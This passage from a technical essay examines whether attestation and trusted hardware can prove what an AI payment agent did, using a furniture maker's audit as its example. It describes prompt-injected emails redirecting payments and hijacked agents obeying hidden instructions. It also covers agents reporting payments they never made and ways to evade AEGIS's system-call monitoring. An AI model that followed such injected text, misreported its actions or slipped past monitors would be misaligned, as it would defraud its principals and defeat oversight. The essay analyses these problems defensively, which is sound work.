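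If the furniture maker had a 1 in 50 chance of being able to forge each of the three signatures, and these chances were independent, it would have a 1 in 125,000 chance of being able to forge them all. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because TEE.fail used one kind of equipment against both Intel and AMD, and three clouds that all used Intel would share every Intel flaw. An orchestrator that sent the same false invoice to all three copies would also get three genuine signatures on it.

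According to the survey, running copies on several machines helps expose false results, because one honest copy is enough, but it puts secrets at greater risk, because any dishonest host can leak a secret that every copy holds. The bank password should therefore not be on all three machines. Multi-party computation, in which each machine holds only part of the secret, would avoid this risk but would add delay and network traffic.

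### Legal orders

A government could compel a cloud provider or chip maker to help it. The survey cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and reports more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A cloud provider under such pressure could watch the data that enters and leaves a TEE.

The next step in the argument, which its author acknowledges is speculation, assumes that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they sell and that a government could make them disclose a particular machine's signing key. The survey cites no case of this, and the power to demand records is narrower than the power to order a company to hand over keys or alter firmware. However, according to enclaive, reports from AWS's SEV-SNP machines use a key whose seed AMD maintains, while those from Azure and Google use a secret inside the chip.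 This suggests that AMD could sign reports for those AWS machines, but it doesn't show that anyone has asked AMD to do so.

Legal orders threaten secrets more than they threaten payment logs, since a government has little reason to falsify a furniture maker's records. Bicakci's grant-scoring agency is a harder case because the government is the party under audit. A rejected applicant might reasonably want the evidence to depend on a cloud provider or chip maker outside that government's reach.

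### When the connection ends at another machine

A genuine report from a well-guarded data centre can still mislead an auditor who is connected to a different computer. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys and the server presents a certificate for its name. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, so the client also learns what software the server loaded.

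Two versions, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a, send the evidence in place of the usual certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that the client can then verify that it has reached a genuine TEE with the right software, but not which one, so an attacker can divert it to the wrong TEE. The wrong TEE could be in another data centre or the same one, as Sardar (2025) had already noted. If the furniture maker runs a spare copy of its orchestrator with a harmless log, the auditor could be reading the spare's log without knowing it.

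In a relay attack, the client checks a real TEE but connects to the attacker's machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the client's encryption ends at that machine, which reads everything and passes the requests on to the genuine service so that nothing seems wrong.

In January 2026, Sardar and two colleagues told an IETF working group that all current products that attest during the handshake were open to relay attacks. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding for the Cocos AI platform and names three other affected systems: Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The researchers used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They tested seven ways of tying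 the evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar's *Intra-handshake.fail* (2026) lists the vulnerability as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

How easily an attacker can carry out a relay attack depends on the design. *TEE Anchor* distinguishes weak designs, whose report data covers only a nonce, from stronger ones that also cover the server's certificate. Against a stronger design, the attacker needs a private key that has leaked from the TEE. That requirement gives a WhatsApp user some reassurance, but it gives less to an auditor investigating the server's owner, who could extract the key. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not attestation itself. The company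 has a commercial interest in that argument, but the evidence supports it because the hardware signed accurate reports throughout.

### Repairs to attested TLS

One fix is to attest after the handshake, when both sides share keys that the evidence can cover. According to *TEE Anchor*, this should prevent relays. The paper also proposes its own endorsements as a defence, arguing that a trustworthy organisation's data centre would keep out the physical attacks that leak keys.

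Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which verifies that the server's temporary key for the connection came from inside the protected virtual machine. It holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds. A company can add it without changing its applications, certificates or TLS software.

The IETF now has a working group for attested TLS, called SEAT. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF working group whose charter includes formal analysis, so any standard it produces should undergo that analysis before companies adopt it.

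### A log collector that trusts the connection

In an audit, the operator itself may relay the evidence. Suppose the furniture maker rents a machine from Google and starts the approved orchestrator on it, but doesn't let it make any payments. An altered orchestrator in the workshop makes the real payments. The auditor's log collector connects to the workshop and sends a nonce. The workshop forwards the nonce to the rented machine and returns that machine's genuine report, which also passes Google's location checks.

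If the report covers only the nonce, and the collector then accepts whatever arrives over the connection, the workshop can list a 6,000 euro payment as 4,000 euros and leave out the 9,000 euro payment.

A collector that checks a signature on every record is much harder to deceive. It takes the orchestrator's public key from the report data, not from the connection, and rejects any record that doesn't verify under that key. The private key is on the rented machine, so the workshop's own records fail this check.

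| | Collector trusts the connection | Collector checks every record |
|---|---|---|
| Relay reads the records | Yes | Yes |
| Relay changes an amount | Yes, unnoticed | No, the signature fails |
| Relay drops a record | Yes, unnoticed | Yes, but a hash chain or record count can expose it |
| Another auditor can check the log later | No | Yes, with the report and certificates |

The last row holds because both ends of a TLS connection have the same keys. The auditor could have written the received data herself, so her copy alone proves nothing to a court. A copy signed by the orchestrator is stronger evidence because she can't forge the signature.

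Signatures also carry the evidence of location through to the payment, provided that every link holds:

```
cloud's endorsement or register entry
  → platform number in the attestation evidence
    → public key in the report data
      → signature on record 812
```

The rented orchestrator could still sign a forged bank reply unless it authenticates the bank directly. Only the bank statement would show the 9,000 euro payment from the workshop.

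## Attesting what an agent did: AEGIS and Proof of Execution

Suppose every check described so far succeeds. The furniture maker runs the approved orchestrator on genuine hardware in a guarded data centre, and the attestation report contains the auditor's fresh nonce. Just before the timber merchant's invoice arrives, the agent reads an email that seems to come from the merchant but gives a thief's account number as the merchant's new one. The model copies the number into its payment order, the orchestrator confirms that 4,000 euros is under the cap, and the bank sends the money.

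The attestation report and the action record are both correct, as in the earlier case of an invoice with hidden instructions, but here the email doesn't need to contain an instruction. *SPA* (2026), a defence for agents that keep information between requests, points out that an agent can follow exactly the steps its user intended while an attacker chooses one value, such as the account that receives a transfer.

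AEGIS and Proof of Execution, two systems from 2026, are attempts to produce evidence about an agent's actions and not only about its software.

### How a valid report can accompany a wrong payment

A measurement describes software as it loads. An attacker who later exploits a memory error in the orchestrator can make it run pieces of its own code in a harmful order. Abera, Asokan and colleagues explain in *C-FLAT* (2016) that this leaves the program's hash unchanged, so ordinary attestation still succeeds.

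The thief's email works without exploiting a memory error, because the orchestrator is supposed to give incoming emails to the model and act on the model's replies. Text that arrives after the measurement can therefore steer unaltered software. Measuring the model's weights and standing instructions, as Bicakci proposes, wouldn't expose the email either, because the email changes neither.

The approved code may also contain a flaw. For example, it may never compare the account number with the supplier's details. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, observed that an attested program can have bugs or behave maliciously. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for protecting services that relay requests to language models, likewise states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity".

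Finally, the recorded outcome may differ from what happened. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, describes operations that an agent claims to have performed but hasn't. An orchestrator that logged the model's statement "I have paid the invoice" could therefore record a payment that never took place. Logging the tool call is better, but it still doesn't show that the payment went through. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where an agent's data came from, explicitly uses a call's recorded arguments and destination in its experiments, not the outcome outside the system.

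These problems need different remedies. Measuring the program as it runs can expose the memory attack, a source code review can find the missing comparison, and the bank statement can show whether the money moved. The email is harder to deal with because the software worked as its programmers intended, so an auditor needs a rule about payments to say what went wrong.

### Semantic attestation: checking a program's properties

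Haldar and colleagues argued that attestation is weak because it identifies a file, when people want to know how remote software behaves. They proposed putting a trusted runtime between the hardware and the program. (They call it a virtual machine, meaning the kind that runs Java programs rather than the confidential virtual machines described earlier.) Ordinary attestation covers the runtime, which then examines the program, monitors it as it runs and reports whether it has the properties the remote party asked about.

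The auditor could, for example, ask the runtime to confirm that the orchestrator can open connections only to the bank and the model provider. She could also send the runtime her own program to analyze the orchestrator. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and used it for a peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing system.

Their approach also makes updates easier. If users can install any combination of ten patches, a program has 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions, each with its own measurement. A verifier that checks for a property can accept every version that has it. But the runtime can't tell by analysing the code whether an account belongs to the timber merchant, because that isn't a property of the program.

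### Control-flow attestation: checking the path through a program

Abera and colleagues measured which instructions a program executed. They divided the program into blocks that end wherever execution can branch, and an isolated measurement engine updated a hash at each branch:

`new hash = Hash( old hash, identifier of the block just executed )`

The verifier computes the hashes of all permitted paths in advance. If an attacker makes the program jump to a block that shouldn't follow the current one, the final hash matches none of them. A loop would produce a different hash for each number of repetitions, so the engine measures each path through a loop separately and reports how often the program took it.

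Abera and colleagues tested this on syringe pump software with about 13,000 instructions. In one attack, they corrupted the variable that sets the dose. The program still followed a permitted path, but it repeated the pumping loop the wrong number of times, and the reported count revealed the change. In another, they made the program register a key press that had not happened. The measurement showed which key was registered, but a verifier could recognise the attack only by knowing that nobody had touched the keypad.

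Measuring added 1.2 seconds to the delivery of half a millilitre, which can take an hour. The overhead would matter more for a complex program. Abera and colleagues acknowledge that finding all possible paths through a general program is an open problem. An orchestrator with its libraries is much larger than a syringe pump's controller.

Even a perfect measurement of the path wouldn't expose the thief. The orchestrator does the same things for both accounts:

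```
receive order → amount under 5,000? yes → send to bank → write record
```

The account number is data that does not change this path, so the honest payment and the theft have the same hash. Abera and colleagues exclude such data-only attacks. Measuring the path inside the model would be no more useful, because a language model performs largely the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the email contains, and the choice of account depends on the numbers being multiplied and added.

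### AEGIS: comparing an agent's actions with its job

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, which compares a program's visible actions with a list of permitted ones instead of following the program's execution. They built it for computing clusters that many research groups share. They are concerned about what they call a hijacked authorised agent, which has a legitimate user's credentials but follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a data file or a tool's output. Access controls don't stop such an agent, because its user has permission to read the files.

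AEGIS gives each job a profile with five kinds of constraint. They cover the files an agent may use, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, its running time and memory, and the flow of data between projects and agents. A profile for the payment agent might include:

```
files:     read invoices; never read payroll
network:   bank and model provider only
tools:     payment program only
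data out:  at most 50 KB per job
```

A user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive one from a task description. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review the result when much depends on it. The system signs the profile and ties it to the job number so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile.

On each machine, a collector uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The collector records six kinds of system call, the requests through which programs open files, read, write, connect to a network address, send data and start other programs. Every second it signs a bundle containing the list of accesses, the data volumes and a hash of the agent's process state. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile and returns a verdict ranging from "compliant" to "critical violation". Depending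 on the verdict, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, AEGIS can raise an alert even though each action looks harmless by itself.

If an email persuaded the payment agent to copy the payroll file to the thief's server, AEGIS would catch the copying because it breaks the rules on files and network addresses. AEGIS would miss the changed account number. The agent contacts the permitted bank and sends about the same amount of data whether or not the number was changed, and the probes count bytes without reading the payment order they contain.

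### Four attacks, four detections

Li and colleagues tried four attacks on one AMD-based machine with 256 processor cores. They hid instructions in shared files, left them in a temporary folder used by several jobs, compromised a tool, and had two agents cooperate to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds.

The verifier received the evidence half a second after each attack began because the researchers started the attacks midway through a one-second reporting period. With ten-second periods, detection took five seconds.

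A half-second delay in detection is acceptable when someone is copying a large dataset. The attacks sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them, but a payment order can be that small, so the bank might already have it by then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS doesn't prevent the initial attack and that sensitive uses may need checks that block an action before it happens.

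They also replayed fixed sequences of actions to find out which checks mattered.

| Checks switched on | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| All | 4 of 4 |
| All except volume limits | 3 of 4 |
| All except sensitive-file detection | 3 of 4 |
| All except comparison between agents | 3 of 4 |
| All except patterns of known malicious instructions | 3 of 4 |
| Rules on file paths only | 0 of 4 |

With its default settings, AEGIS would have missed the compromised tool in this test because the pattern check is off. On the real machine, the same type of attack also broke rules on sensitive files and outgoing data, so it is unclear how much a deployment would depend on recognising known patterns.

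AEGIS did better than the alternatives on the same sequences. A network filter for leaked data, a file audit and a strict sandbox each detected two attacks, and a system that looked for unusual behaviour in individual agents detected none. However, the researchers chose both the attacks and the rules, and the replayed sequences give the same result every time. The researchers also don't name the language model behind the agents. The results therefore show that the rules detect these actions, but not how often a real agent would take them or how well AEGIS would work against an attacker who had studied its rules.

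AEGIS raised no alerts over 42 actions in six legitimate workflows. Even if those actions were independent, that result would be statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%, or about 14 false alarms a day for an agent making 200 payments a day.

The central verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The probes added more overhead, making files take 24% longer to open and 28% longer to read in tests that did nothing else. Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit for real programs.

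The six probes also leave gaps. Linux has other ways to send data and open files, including `sendmsg` and the `io_uring` interface, and an agent that used them would avoid some of the system calls AEGIS records. An enclave's logger has the same problem with events that never reach it.

The AEGIS collector signs evidence in software, without a hardware root of trust. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy. That assumption suits a computing centre checking its users' agents. But when the auditor is checking the furniture maker, the company controls all three and could make the collector omit any evidence.

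### Proof of Execution: approval before effect

AEGIS looks at actions after they begin. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, require approval first. They work at the company AlphaBitCore, and their system combines the authorisation for an action, its effect, its history and the material needed to replay it. In the payment case, it would work like this:

1. The finance director's mandate becomes a contract, which states what the agent may do, for how long and under which policy.
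2. The planner, here the language model, proposes a payment. It has no authority to make one.
3. The Gateway compares the proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
4. The Effector, the only component with the bank credentials, sends a description of the payment to the Recorder and waits for a signed receipt.
5. The Effector pays.

A validator can later examine the contract *C*, the trace of events *T* and the replay context *R*, which includes software versions, random seeds and saved inputs. It returns "valid" only if *C*, *T* and *R* are well formed and pass five checks.

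| Check | In the payment case |
|---|---|
| The contract was in force | The Gateway started the job under M-17 before the mandate expired or the director withdrew it |
| Each effect had permission | A signed "allow" came before the payment and covered it |
| Refusals had no effect | No payment followed a "deny" |
| The history is intact | The signatures, hashes and order of events match |
| The replay context matches | The hash in each event agrees with the saved inputs and settings |

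The first two checks deal with the withdrawn mandate from the discussion of action evidence packages. If the director withdrew M-17 at 13:00 and the withdrawal reached the system's revocation log, a payment at 14:02 would fail. Rhodes and Kang use the Recorder's clock for this, so whoever controls that clock can affect the result.

If the agent needs a receipt before it can pay, it can't pay first and leave out the record. But the event can't contain the bank's reply, because the bank hasn't received the order yet. If the bank then refuses the payment, the system needs to record the refusal as another event, or it will look from the log as if the money moved.

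Replay could help the auditor investigate the theft if the system had saved the thief's email among the inputs. She could then find the false account number and see how it led to the payment. But replay assumes that the same inputs always produce the same result, and rounding can change a model's answer. The system would therefore have to save the model's output and reuse it instead of running the model again. An exact replay would then reproduce the payment to the thief, but it wouldn't show that the payment was wrong.

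### What the proof proves

Rhodes and Kang include a mathematical proof with their design. They show that the chance of an attacker getting a "valid" verdict for an execution that broke one of the system's guarantees is at most the sum of four terms:

```
  chance of breaking the signatures or hashes
+ chance that an effect went unrecorded
+ chance that an action used an undeclared input
+ chance of a clock error
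```

With sound cryptography, the first term is close to zero. The others depend on how carefully the operator runs the system, and Rhodes and Kang give no values for them. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that an employee had copied the bank credentials and used them to make an unrecorded payment, the bound would be at least 1 in 1,000, however strong the signatures were.

The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the Gateway's or Recorder's signing keys. The prototype is ordinary software that runs without a TEE, and Rhodes and Kang say their method doesn't replace one. A furniture maker with both keys could write a contract, a trace and a replay context that agreed with each other but described payments that never happened.

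When an execution passes, the system issues a certificate signed with the Gateway's key, the same key that approves the payments. The auditor would do better to obtain the contract, trace and context and run the validator herself than to rely on this certificate. Even then, she would need evidence from outside the company that the Gateway and Recorder had worked as specified.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution, averaged over 1,000 trials. This made a very short action 66% slower but a batch of 50 parallel actions only 4.4% slower. A trace of eight events took up 1.1 KB after compression. The saved emails and documents could take 10 to 100 times as much space, but even at 100 times, 200 payments a day would need only about 22 MB.

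Rhodes and Kang also injected two types of attack, with 10,000 trials of each. In one, the Effector acted without a Gateway decision. In the other, they replaced, reordered or deleted events in the trace. The validator rejected every altered trace and accepted every unaltered one. As they acknowledge, this confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't establish its security. Every trace in which the Effector had skipped the Gateway still contained an event for the validator to reject. They didn't test a payment that left no event, which the validator could not have detected.

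### The verdict depends on the rules and the observations

Both systems apply rules to observations:

`verdict = check( rules, observations )`

AEGIS attests that its collector reported certain system calls and that its verifier found no violation of the profile. Proof of Execution attests that a trace passed certain checks under a contract. Neither can flag an action that its rules permit or its observations leave out, so calling the result an attestation of behaviour overstates it.

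| Event | AEGIS | Proof of Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contacts the thief's server | Detects it if the profile limits network addresses | Blocks it if network access goes through the Gateway |
| Agent proposes paying 6,000 euros | Misses it | Blocks it if the Gateway enforces the cap |
| Agent pays 4,000 euros into the thief's account | Misses it | Blocks it only if the rules cover account numbers |
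| Employee pays 9,000 euros from another computer | Misses it | Misses it |

Li and colleagues likewise write that their guarantee is only as strong as the constraint profile. Rhodes and Kang also state that a contract that authorises harmful actions produces an execution that is valid but harmful. They aim to limit what a misled planner can do, not to prevent prompt injection.

If the checker ran in a TEE, the auditor could confirm that the furniture maker had run an unaltered checker with the rules she had read. *KNOX* (2026) takes this approach, using a hardware-protected virtual machine to attest each step of an agent's run, including policy generation, every model call and every decision. It derives the policy from the user's original request and signs the two together, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later. If the finance director's request came first, the thief's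 email couldn't influence the rules. But the signature doesn't show that the policy captured what the director wanted.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and lists hardware-backed attestation of agents' actions as future work. Chu considers adapting TEEs to language models a significant engineering challenge, as these models need a lot of memory, produce output piece by piece and can give different answers to the same question.

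### Why a payment limit is still worth proving

Attesting a checker can still be useful when the rule it enforces is precise. There is no precise test for whether an agent acted sensibly, but a short program can decide whether a payment exceeds 5,000 euros, without the misclassifications that Jin and colleagues found in guardrails that judge language. Suppose the program runs in a TEE and holds the only key the bank accepts. If the hardware and the code are sound, no order above 5,000 euros can reach the bank with a valid signature, whatever the model has read. Testing the model couldn't establish this, because nobody can try every possible email.

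The same method can protect the account number. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, checks where the important fields of a tool call came from. An agent may read and quote an email, but text that an attacker could have written can't set a protected field, such as the recipient, unless trusted code has validated it for that exact purpose. For the furniture maker, the rule might be:

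```
sign the order only if
    amount is at most 5,000 EUR
    and account number matches the supplier register
    and this invoice has no earlier payment
```

This would have stopped the theft, because the number in the email wouldn't have matched the register. The model could still have been fooled, but its mistake wouldn't have reached the bank.

Santos-Grueiro tested his system on 400 software tasks performed by an agent. He observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting past the checks. The agent safely completed 231 of the tasks but not the other 169, about 42%, so the test is stronger evidence of the system's safety than of its usefulness. He treats the quality of the agent's work as a separate question. His design also relies on a trustworthy host, which a dishonest operator wouldn't provide, so an auditor would also need attestation of the checking code.

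She would also have to read every rule in force. *AESP* (2026), a payment system for agents, automatically approves a payment if any active policy permits it. If the furniture maker had one policy allowing timber payments up to 5,000 euros and an emergency policy allowing payments up to 10,000 euros to any approved supplier, AESP would approve a 9,000 euro timber payment to an approved supplier. A proof that the software enforced the 5,000 euro policy would be true but misleading, so the attested configuration has to include all the policies.

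The thief could also target the supplier register by writing to an employee instead of the agent and asking for a change to the merchant's details. If the employee made the change, the new number would match and the payment would go through. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) suggests using facts signed by outside institutions as inputs to the rules. The merchant's bank could sign a statement of who holds the account, and the program could require that statement before paying. An auditor could later check the bank's signature and apply the same rule to the same facts to confirm the decision.

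Some useful rules require the program to keep a record of earlier actions. A cap on each invoice doesn't stop a thief who is an approved supplier, or has got into the register, from sending ten false invoices for 4,900 euros each. A daily limit of 10,000 euros would stop the third payment, but only if the program has stored the total of the first two. An operator could reset that total with the rollback attack described earlier, so proving that the limit was enforced also requires a hardware counter or an outside witness.
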